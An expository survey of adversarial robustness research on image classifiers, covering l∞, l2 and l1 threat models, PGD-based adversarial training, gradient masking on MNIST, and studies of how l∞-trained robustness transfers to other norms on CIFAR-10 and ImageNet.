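# Transfer of adversarial robustness from l∞ training to l1 and l2 attacks

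## Norms, threat models and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the altered picture usually looks unchanged to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and many papers on attacks and defences followed. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which researchers attack the model while it learns and train it on the attacked images.

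Adversarial training requires a limit on how much an input may be changed. The limit consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius, which is the largest size allowed. Most robust image classifiers have been trained with a limit on the l∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A real attacker can ignore that limit and, for instance, make large changes to a few pixels. The training usually still gives some protection against attacks limited in the l2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), but much less against attacks limited in the l1 norm (the sum of absolute changes).

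### Three norms and their usual radii

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a list has d = 3,072 coordinates. Each runs from 0 to 1, and 1/255 is one step of the ordinary 8-bit colour scale. A perturbation δ is a list of changes of the same length, and the norms measure it as follows:

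$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

A threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Here it is the ball of perturbations δ with norm at most ε, excluding any that would push a pixel value below 0 or above 1.

With the customary l∞ radius of 8/255, an attacker may move each of the 3,072 values up or down by up to eight steps of the colour scale. The result is a faint grain over the whole picture. An l2 radius instead limits the sum of the squared changes, which the attacker can divide among the values in any way. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 in one value, 0.1 in each of 25 values, or about 2.3/255 in every value. Gradient-based l2 attacks move each value in proportion to its influence on the loss, so the change tends to be patchy.

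In l1, a radius of 12 can change twelve values from 0 to 1. The same budget spread evenly over the whole image changes each value by less than one colour step, so strong l1 attacks concentrate on a few values. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, calculated that the most damaging single step in l1 changes on the order of 2ε coordinates, or about 24 of the 3,072. A viewer would see a few specks of the wrong colour in an otherwise unchanged picture. The limits of the pixel range also matter most in l1, because a value already at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, however much budget is left.

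The radii in common use are these:

| Dataset | ε∞ | ε2 | ε1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet (d = 150,528) | 4/255 | 2 | 75 or 255 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and most classifiers take its images at 224 by 224 pixels. It has no agreed l1 radius. Croce and Hein (2021) used 255 in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, while Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used 75 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. An l1 score on ImageNet is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which radius was used.

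In principle, the radius should be small enough that the correct label never changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the main public benchmark of robust classifiers, gives this as the reason for the established values. Convenience also plays a part. Croce and Hein used ε2 = 2 for their ImageNet fine-tuning experiments partly because robust models still scored around 40% at that radius. No norm tracks human vision closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the norm ball as a threat model, not a complete account of perceptual similarity. *RobustBench* likewise describes robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

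### The training objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly all later work uses. For a network with parameters θ, a loss L, images x with labels y, and a set S of allowed perturbations, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

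The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on those worst cases. The norm affects the objective only by defining S, the set of allowed perturbations. If the loss were low for every δ in S, no attack within S could succeed, but the objective does not constrain the loss for perturbations outside S.

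Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point of S and repeats

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta^t + \alpha\, s(g^t)\big), \qquad g^t = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta^t, y)$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is a step size, s turns the gradient into a direction, and Π projects the result back into S. (Here the gradient steps climb the loss, despite the method's name.)

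The right direction depends on the norm. As Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set out, each step should be the vector v of norm at most 1 that maximises the product v·g, which is the predicted rise in loss. For the two norms in which PGD has a settled form, this gives

$$s_\infty(g) = \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad s_2(g) = \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

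An l∞ constraint limits each coordinate separately, so the best attack step moves every coordinate by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss, however small its gradient. In l2 the coordinates share a budget, and the best step moves each one in proportion to its gradient. In l1 the best step moves only the coordinate with the largest gradient, which makes plain PGD slow and has caused problems in measuring l1 robustness.

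Projection is simple for l∞ and l2. For l∞, the attack clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. For l2, the attack scales the perturbation δ down to length ε if it is longer, then clips the perturbed image to the range from 0 to 1.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, which is more than enough to move any coordinate from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. Each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch as if it were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions and exact maxima. Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, and PGD finds only local maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

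They also tested how much the local maxima matter by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs found different perturbations with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients, and described PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary. This claim covers only attacks that search the same ball, so it does not guarantee robustness within a ball of another shape.

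### Clean and robust accuracy

The resulting model is evaluated on clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict definition of RobustBench, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in S. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable, so papers report accuracy under the strongest attack tried. This is an upper bound, and a stronger attack on the same model can lower it. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy, but its accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

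Weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the user doesn't have to tune. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best CIFAR-10 model in the l∞ ranking reaches 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy.

Robust accuracies in different norms do not share a scale, because the radii set the difficulty. Bunzel's averages show this: the listed CIFAR-10 models trained for l∞ keep 53.44% at 8/255, and those trained for l2 keep 76.36% at 0.5. Bunzel considers the l2 setting simply the weaker threat. So when a model scores higher in an unseen norm than in the one it trained on, that may reflect an easy radius. (For attackers who may choose among norms there is a stricter score, union accuracy, the share of images that withstand all the attacks.)

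### How l∞ became the default

The preference for l∞ goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which starts from sensor precision. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a perturbation whose every element is smaller than that. Limiting the size of each element in this way is an l∞ constraint.

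They then showed why even a linear model violates this expectation. If a weight vector w has n entries of average magnitude m, adding the perturbation η = ε·sign(w) to the input changes the output by w·η = εmn. The perturbation's l∞ norm stays at ε as n grows, but its effect grows in proportion to n, so in a high-dimensional image many imperceptible pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. The fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a network's loss, taking one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient.

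The method made adversarial training practical because it needs only one gradient computation per image, whereas earlier attacks needed a slow optimisation for each one. On the MNIST handwritten digits, training on adversarial examples made this way cut a network's error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner observed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the attack was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

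Mądry and colleagues took both the l∞ norm and the sign step from earlier work. They described the l∞ ball as a natural notion that others had recently studied, and used sign steps because these make the step size simpler to choose. They also named richer notions of similarity as an important direction for later work. None of this gives a reason to expect attackers to stay within an l∞ limit. The precision argument does not cover the radii in use either, since 4/255 and 8/255 are four and eight times the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

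Habit and benchmarks have also favoured l∞. Of the 186 robust models that Bunzel took from RobustBench, 166 belong to l∞ rankings and 20 to an l2 ranking; there was no l1 ranking. Singh and colleagues chose l∞ for their ImageNet training because it was the most popular and best-studied setup. The convention still holds in late 2026. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) uses four ImageNet models, all trained in l∞ at 4/255 with three-step PGD. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) refers to PGD as the standard reference attack for l∞ robustness. A robust classifier available for download was therefore most likely trained without l2 or l1 attacks.

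### What l∞ robustness guarantees in l2 and l1

Suppose such a model were perfect in its own threat model, so that no perturbation within 8/255 could change its answer on a CIFAR-10 image. Some protection in the other norms would follow from geometry alone. For any perturbation,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

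By the first chain, the l2 and l1 balls of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) lie inside the l∞ ball of the same radius. Larger l2 or l1 balls don't fit, because they contain perturbations that change a single coordinate by more than 8/255. By the other two inequalities, the points of the l∞ ball farthest from its center in l2 and l1 distance are its corners, where all 3,072 coordinates have changed by 8/255. Their l2 length is 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, and their l1 length is 8/255 × 3072 ≈ 96.4.

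| Attack norm and dataset | Largest ball inside the l∞ ball | Usual radius | Farthest point of the l∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| l1, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 12 | 96.4 |
| l2, ImageNet | 0.016 | 2 | 6.09 |
| l1, ImageNet | 0.016 | 75 or 255 | 2,361 |

In every row the usual radius falls between the two extremes, so neither ball contains the other. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, gives the general condition for this: for norms p < q, the radii must satisfy

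$$d^{\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{q}}\,\epsilon_q > \epsilon_p > \epsilon_q$$

On CIFAR-10, neither the l2 ball of radius 0.5 nor the l1 ball of radius 12 contains the other. The l2 ball includes points with an l1 norm of 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 27.7, which is more than 12, and the l1 ball includes points with an l2 norm of 12, which is more than 0.5. If one ball also contained the other, robustness in the larger would guarantee robustness in the smaller.

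The guaranteed radius of 0.031 is about 6% of the usual l2 radius on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% of the usual l1 radius. On ImageNet, the l2 figure is below 1%. Parts of the larger balls are also protected. An l2 change of length 0.5 stays within the l∞ limit of 8/255 if it is spread evenly over at least 255 coordinates, and an l1 change of size 12 does so if it is spread evenly over at least 383. An attacker can exceed the limit by concentrating the change on fewer coordinates. For example, changing a single coordinate by 0.5 is allowed under the l2 budget but is about 16 times the l∞ limit.

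Croce and Hein showed in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) that, at least for linear classifiers, guarantees in both l∞ and l1 together cover larger l2 perturbations than either guarantee alone. But l∞ training supplies only the l∞ guarantee. The l1 guarantee may be hard to add, since Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple data model, robustness to one of these norms rules out robustness to the other.

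Geometry therefore guarantees almost no robustness at ε2 = 0.5 or ε1 = 12, but it does not rule it out. Training changes the classifier well beyond the l∞ ball it trains on, and may move the decision boundary away from the images in directions that no l∞ attack explored. Testing this requires training a classifier against l∞ attacks, the seen threat model, then attacking it in l2 or l1, the unseen ones, and counting the images it still classifies correctly.

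In transfer across norms, the model stays the same and the attacker's norm changes. The literature also uses "transfer" in an older sense, for attacks made on one model and used against another with the same norm and radius. Szegedy and colleagues found that these attacks often succeed, as Goodfellow and colleagues recount, which lets an attacker work without access to the target. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 64.2% accuracy against seven-step PGD images made on an independently trained copy, compared with 50.0% when attacked directly. Both figures are for l∞ at 8/255 and don't measure robustness to l2 or l1 attacks.

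## The first transfer tests, 2017 to 2019

Mądry and colleagues ran the first transfer test on their own networks. Besides the CIFAR-10 model, they had trained a small network on MNIST, whose images are 28 by 28 pixels (d = 784) in grey-scale. Most of the pixels are pure black or pure white. They used an l∞ radius of 0.3, about ten times the usual radius for CIFAR-10. The network correctly classified 98.8% of clean test digits and 89.3% under the strongest l∞ attack they tried, which was 100 steps of PGD restarted 20 times.

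"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reported that an MNIST network trained only against l∞ attacks kept "quite good accuracy" under l2-bounded PGD, even at ε2 = 4.5. The paper noted that changes of that size could confuse people too. The accuracy measurement was wrong, but nobody explained why until 2019. Had it been right, l∞ training would have protected the network against changes quite unlike the ones it trained on. An l2 budget of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 black pixels white, whereas the l∞ limit in training was 0.3 per pixel.

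### Sparse attacks on the MNIST model

Mądry's group released the MNIST network as a public challenge, with the rule that no pixel may change by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the rule. Their main tool was the elastic-net attack, or EAD, which does not search inside a fixed ball. It looks for the cheapest perturbation δ that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer t:

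$$\min_\delta \; c\, f(x+\delta, t) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

$$f(x', t) = \max\Big\{\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

Here Z_j is the network's raw score for class j. The function f falls until class t leads every other class by a margin κ, after which only the two size terms are left to reduce. The constant c, chosen by binary search, sets the weight given to success relative to size. With β = 0, this is Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. The squared l2 term barely penalizes very small changes, while the l1 term penalizes all changes in proportion to their size. Raising β therefore removes the faint changes and leaves a few strong ones.

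Sharma and Chen took 1,000 random test images and drew a random wrong target class for each. They never used the gradients of the l∞-trained network. Instead they built the perturbations on three undefended networks of the same design and then ran the l∞-trained network on the results. A larger κ makes such examples more likely to work on another network, and also more visible. For PGD they tried l∞ radii from 0.1 to 1 and kept the smallest one that gave the highest success rate. These are the results when the network had to output the target class:

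| Attack | Success | Mean l1 size | Mean l2 size | Mean l∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| PGD without random starts | 75.1% | 144.5 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack (κ = 50) | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| Elastic-net attack (κ = 50) | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

EAD succeeded most often and with the least l1 distortion. It worked best with β at 0.01, the largest value tested, so a larger β, which favors sparse changes more strongly, might have worked better.

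This is weak evidence about l1 robustness. A perturbation with an l1 size of 93 can turn 93 pixels, about an eighth of the image, from black to white, whereas later MNIST tests allow an l1 radius of about 10. Sharma and Chen did not fix an l1 budget, so they did not measure robust accuracy for any l1 ball, and their averages cover only successful adversarial examples. When they lowered the margin to κ = 10, the mean l1 size dropped to about 26 and targeted success dropped to 27.4%. The PGD results also fall outside the network's training threat model, since the attack radius of 0.6 is twice the training radius. Mądry and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

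The paper makes a better case against l∞ as a measure of visible change. When any wrong class counted as success, PGD and EAD both succeeded on more than 99% of images, but PGD needed nearly five times the l1 distortion. Sharma and Chen show examples from the two attacks side by side, both with an l∞ distortion of about 0.8. The PGD digits are covered in noise, while the EAD digits are much cleaner. They judged the images by eye and did not test viewers, but the difference is plain enough. An l∞ limit of 0.3 excludes the cleaner EAD images but allows PGD images on which, they say, the noise is already visible.

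They also checked whether a defender could train with a larger l∞ ball. With a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the network's accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and attacked digits, about what it would get by always answering with the same digit. The radius would have to be 1 to cover a pixel that flips from black to white.

### Attacks that use no gradients

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the released network directly and kept, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of their attacks found. Several of these attacks were decision-based, meaning that they use only the class a model outputs, not its gradients. The Boundary Attack, for l2, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping it misclassified. Schott and colleagues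 added a Pointwise Attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. It adds black and white specks until the model errs, then restores changed pixels one at a time until it can restore no more without the model classifying the image correctly.

Within an l2 radius of 1.5, the l∞-trained network kept 88% accuracy under the l2 version of PGD but only 37% under the Boundary Attack. Taking the best attack for each image lowered its accuracy to 35%. An undefended network did worse under l2 PGD (13%) than under the Boundary Attack (21%). Gradient attacks such as PGD are normally stronger than the Boundary Attack because they use more information about the model. When they do much worse, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the attack and the model looks more robust than it is.

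Schott and colleagues also reported the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, a measure that doesn't require choosing a radius. The median l2 size was 1.4 for the l∞-trained network, but they read the l2 plot of Mądry and colleagues as implying a median above 5.

Their count of changed pixels is just as damaging, and it also applies to l1. Changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool the l∞-trained network on half of the test digits, compared with nine or fewer for the undefended network. When 12 pixels could change, the l∞-trained network's accuracy fell to 0%, while the undefended network kept 19%. No pixel can change by more than 1, so a change to 12 pixels has an l1 norm of at most 12 and an l2 norm of at most √12 ≈ 3.5. The l∞-trained network's true accuracy was therefore about zero at ε1 = 12 and at an l2 radius of 4.5, where Mądry and colleagues had seen quite good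 accuracy.

The l∞ training helped a little against smaller l2 changes. The undefended network kept 8% accuracy at ε2 = 1.5, with a median perturbation size of 1.1, so the l∞-trained network did better on both measures. Schott and colleagues nonetheless wrote that the l∞-trained network's l2 perturbations were as small as those of undefended networks and that the defence "overfits" on l∞. Tramèr and Boneh thought the word somewhat unfair, because the network resists l∞ attacks, as it was trained to do.

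Schott and colleagues proposed a classifier that learns a generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. It too was much more robust in one norm than the other, keeping 80% accuracy at ε2 = 1.5 but only 8% at ε∞ = 0.3. A variant that first rounded every pixel to black or white reversed the pattern, with 39% at ε2 = 1.5 and 77% at ε∞ = 0.3.

### Threshold filters and gradient masking

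Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues had noticed that their l∞-trained networks used only three of the 32 filters there, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter like that does not combine neighbouring pixels. It takes one pixel value x, rescales it and passes it through a ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. The result is a threshold at some value τ:

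$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha(x-\tau)\big), \qquad \frac{dz}{dx} = \begin{cases} 0 & x < \tau \\ \alpha & x > \tau \end{cases}$$

In one of the networks from the public challenge, Tramèr and Boneh found τ ≈ 0.3 in two of the filters and τ ≈ 0.7 in the third. These values match the limits of an l∞ attack of radius 0.3, which can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no less than 0.7.

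Under an l∞ attack, hardly any filter switches on or off. Most of an MNIST image is black background, where the three filters output zero whatever the attacker does. The other filters, whose weights are very small, still pass some signal, and the loss stays smooth, though rather flat. PGD can follow its slope to the worst case, so the l∞ measurement is reliable.

An l2 attack with a radius of 2 can change individual pixels by more than 0.3. It can raise 44 black pixels to the threshold or turn four completely white, and an l1 attack with a radius of 10 can turn ten white. Once a pixel passes 0.3, the filters with large weights activate and override the rest, which can change the network's answer. But a gradient attack can't identify which pixels to change, because every background pixel starts below the threshold, where the slope is zero. The loss barely changes as a pixel brightens from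 0 to 0.3, and then it jumps. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two test digits and found the steps that this explanation predicts, with the successful perturbation at right angles to the one PGD had found.

Decision-based attacks avoid the difficulty because they start on the far side of the step, from an image that the network already misclassifies, and move back toward the original. Estimating gradients numerically does not help, since small trial changes stay on the flat part of the step. This fits a result of Schott and colleagues, whose l2 PGD still left 88% accuracy when they replaced the true gradients with numerical estimates. Tramèr and Boneh recount that Li and colleagues had earlier attributed the masking to the network's small gradients. Small gradients cannot be the full explanation, because they are no larger under l∞ attacks, which work.

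Schott and colleagues also tested thresholding without adversarial training, by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before it reached the first layer of an ordinary network. This network kept 64% accuracy at ε∞ = 0.3 but only 3% at ε2 = 1.5, less than the undefended network. Much of the l∞ robustness on MNIST can therefore come from thresholding, which suits black-and-white images but does not protect against l2 attacks.

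Tramèr and Boneh trained a separate network for each norm, with radii of 0.3 in l∞, 2 in l2 and 10 in l1, and attacked each network with several methods on 1,000 test digits. Their l1 gradient attack, SLIDE, updates many coordinates at each step, while plain PGD updates one.

| Training | l1: SLIDE | l1: Pointwise | l1: all attacks | l2: PGD | l2: Boundary | l2: all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
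| None | 13.0% | 72.1% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| l∞ | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| l1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 78.5% | 53.0% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| l2 | 70.4% | 89.7% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| All three norms | 72.1% | 69.6% | 62.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

When PGD was the only l2 attack used, the l∞-trained network was more accurate than the network trained on l2 attacks (78.1% against 74.7%). Under all l2 attacks combined, its accuracy fell to 11.3%, little better than the 8.5% of an undefended network. It had no advantage over the undefended network against l1 attacks. Its accuracy was 91.1% under l∞ attacks, but only 6.8% under the attacks of all three norms combined. The small advantage that Schott and colleagues measured at ε2 = 1.5 had almost disappeared at ε2 = 2, although the two groups tested different networks.

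Robustness also failed to transfer from l1 and l2 training to l∞ attacks. The l1-trained network had 0.0% accuracy under l∞ attacks, and the l2-trained network had 0.4%. Much of the robustness did transfer between l1 and l2. The l2-trained network kept 68.0% accuracy under l1 attacks, not far below the l1-trained network's 78.5%.

Tramèr and Boneh were surprised that the networks trained on l1 or l2 alone show no sign of gradient masking. Threshold filters would have given those networks a lower training loss, since the l∞-trained network does better than the l2-trained one under the attack used in l2 training. Training instead produced a solution with a higher loss that held up far better against other attacks.

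Training on all three norms at once was less successful. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions, one that trains on the worst of the three attacks for each image (the last row of the table) and one that trains on all of them. In both cases the network learned thresholds to resist l∞ attacks, and these thresholds kept the l1 and l2 gradient attacks used in training from finding the examples it needed to become robust in those norms. Union accuracy reached 52.4% with the first version and 49.9% with the second. The l2-trained network, the weakest of the three trained on a single norm, kept 71.8% accuracy in its own norm, roughly the union accuracy that a network might have achieved if the norms did not conflict.

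This result was a setback for gradient-based training as well as for transfer. Researchers had believed that training against a strong first-order attack such as PGD would not lead to gradient masking, but on MNIST it did. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training with gradient-free attacks or with methods that prove a bound on the loss, though both require a lot of computation.

### CIFAR-10

Thresholding can help only where pixel values cluster at two extremes, as in MNIST but not in photographs. Tramèr and Boneh found no sign of gradient masking on CIFAR-10. They trained wide residual networks, as Mądry and colleagues had, with an l∞ radius of 4/255 and an l1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Both radii are smaller than those that later became standard.

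| Training | Clean | l∞ | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both norms | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The l∞-trained network kept 19.4% accuracy under SLIDE and 17.6% under the elastic-net attack, compared with 52.7% under the Pointwise Attack. The two gradient attacks, SLIDE and elastic-net, were stronger this time, so the low l1 accuracy is not an artefact. If anything, these figures overstate the network's l1 robustness, because later l1 attacks are stronger.

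Some robustness carried over. The l∞-trained network's 16.4% accuracy under l1 attacks is an improvement on zero, but it is a quarter of what l1 training achieves. The network's union accuracy equals its l1 accuracy, so every test image that survived the l1 attacks also survived the l∞ attacks. The network's weakness to l1 attacks is unsurprising geometrically, since strong l1 attacks concentrate their budget on a few coordinates.

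Transfer in the reverse direction, from l1 to l∞, was much better. The l1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under l∞ attack, three quarters of the l∞-trained network's score, while losing about one point of clean accuracy. This asymmetry is only tentative because it comes from a single pair of radii. An l∞ radius of 8/255 would have been harder on the l1-trained network, and an l1 radius of 12 would have been harder on the l∞-trained one. Still, the result differs sharply from MNIST, where the l1-trained network had no l∞ robustness, and suggests that MNIST was a poor guide to photographs. The conflict between the norms was also milder here than in the simple data model of Tramèr and Boneh's proof, as the network trained on both norms fell only about five points short of the 66.2% upper bound implied by the two single-norm networks.

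They did not test l2 on CIFAR-10. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a fast l2 attack and used it for training. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting models were more robust to l2 attacks than the l∞-trained models of Mądry and colleagues. Fooling them took larger l2 perturbations on average, and they kept higher accuracy under attacks limited to a fixed l2 radius.

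### Thirty-two attacks on ImageNet

All of these experiments used small images, and most of them one radius per norm. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, changed both. They trained ResNet-50 networks, a standard design with 50 layers, on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at the full 224 by 224 resolution. They used five types of attack, each at six or seven radii that doubled from one to the next, for 32 attacks in all. In units where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radii were:

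- l∞: 1/255 to 32/255
- l2: about 0.6 to 19
- l1: 37.5 to 2,400

The remaining two types, JPEG and elastic attacks, do not correspond simply to any of the norms. A JPEG attack changes the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, with a limit on how much any one of them can change. An elastic attack shifts pixels by small distances, so the picture looks slightly warped.

The researchers trained a network for each combination of attack type and maximum radius. They chose the radius for each batch at random between zero and the maximum, which improves accuracy against weak attacks. They then tested the networks against all 32 attacks and arranged the accuracies in a grid, with a row for each network and a column for each attack. Training attacks took 10 steps (30 for the elastic type), and test attacks took at least 50.

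Two features of the set-up raise the accuracies. First, each attack had to reach a wrong class drawn at random, which is harder than reaching the nearest wrong class. Second, the l1 attack was relatively weak. Kang and colleagues considered projection onto an l1 ball cut off by the pixel range too complicated, so they used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm instead. At each step, this algorithm moves the pixels with the largest gradients to the end of their range until it has used up the budget, then averages the result with the previous perturbation, giving each new step a weight that shrinks as 1/t. Tramèr and Boneh tested the same attack and found it clearly weaker than SLIDE, probably because the first few steps count for too much.

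The most useful result is Kang and colleagues' comparison of five l2-trained networks, with radii from 1.2 to 19, and five l∞-trained networks, with radii from 1/255 to 16/255. The l2-trained networks had slightly lower accuracy against l∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others, which were l2, l1, JPEG and elastic. This held at every radius where l∞ training was useful, so a poor choice of l∞ radius does not explain it. Against the stronger half of the attacks, the network trained at the largest l2 radius did at least as well as l∞ training, even when the l∞ radius was chosen separately for each attack. Kang and colleagues cautiously concluded that l2 may be the better norm to train on. The field trained mostly in l∞ and did not change its practice in response.

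Training against one attack can also reduce robustness to others. Training against elastic attacks of radius 4 or more generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all the other types. Kang and colleagues could see this only because they varied the radius.

### Why a single radius can mislead

A model's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy at radius zero and falls to zero at a large enough radius. At small radii every defence seems to transfer, because even a weakly protected model withstands the attacks, and at large radii none does. The result of a test at a single radius therefore depends heavily on the radius chosen.

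Kang and colleagues used their own data to show that the choice of attack radii can mislead. They removed from their grid the small radii for l1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the large radii for l∞ and l2. In the reduced grid, l1 looks like a stronger type of attack than l∞, l2 or JPEG, and training on other types seems to give almost no protection against elastic attacks. Both impressions are false, because the full grid includes l1 attacks that are no stronger than the others and weak elastic attacks that the other kinds of training do resist.

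They proposed two rules for picking a range of attack radii. At the smallest radius, a network trained on the attack should be nearly as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce the accuracy of a network trained on it or alter the images enough to confuse people. Even with these rules, the radii of two attack types do not correspond one to one, so they drew only conclusions that would hold under any rescaling of the radii. By this standard, Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 comparison shows that l∞ training leaves a gap in l1 robustness at the radii they chose, but it does not show how the gap would change at other radii.

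Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this into a score. They attack a model at six radii, add up the six accuracies and divide by the sum of the best accuracies that networks trained on that attack achieve at the same radii:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the model at } \epsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training on the attack, at } \epsilon_k}$$

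A score of 100 means that the model does as well as if it had trained on the attack, with the best training radius for each test radius. The following are some of their scores for the 100-class ImageNet subset:

| Training norm and radius | Clean accuracy | l∞ score | l2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| l∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 |
| l∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 |
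| l∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 |
| l∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 |
| l∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 |
| l2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| l2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 |
| l2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 |
| l2, 19 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 |

On photographs, l∞ training gives substantial l2 robustness. Training at 4/255 raises the l2 score from 17.2 to 73.6, compared with 88.5 for the best l2 training. The score somewhat overstates robustness because weak attacks dominate the sum, with the best l2 accuracies falling from 85.0% at the smallest radius to 19.9% at the largest. A model that matched the best accuracies at the three smallest radii and failed completely at the other three would still score 62.

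The training radius matters as much as the test radius. As the training radius increases from 4/255 to 16/255, the l∞ score rises from 72.1 to 89.1 while the l2 score falls from 73.6 to 60.0. At 32/255 the l2 score is 41.9, lower than that of a network trained at 1/255. Kang and colleagues interpret this as the network fitting l∞ perturbations more closely and losing generality. Based on l∞ robustness alone, 16/255 would have seemed the best setting.

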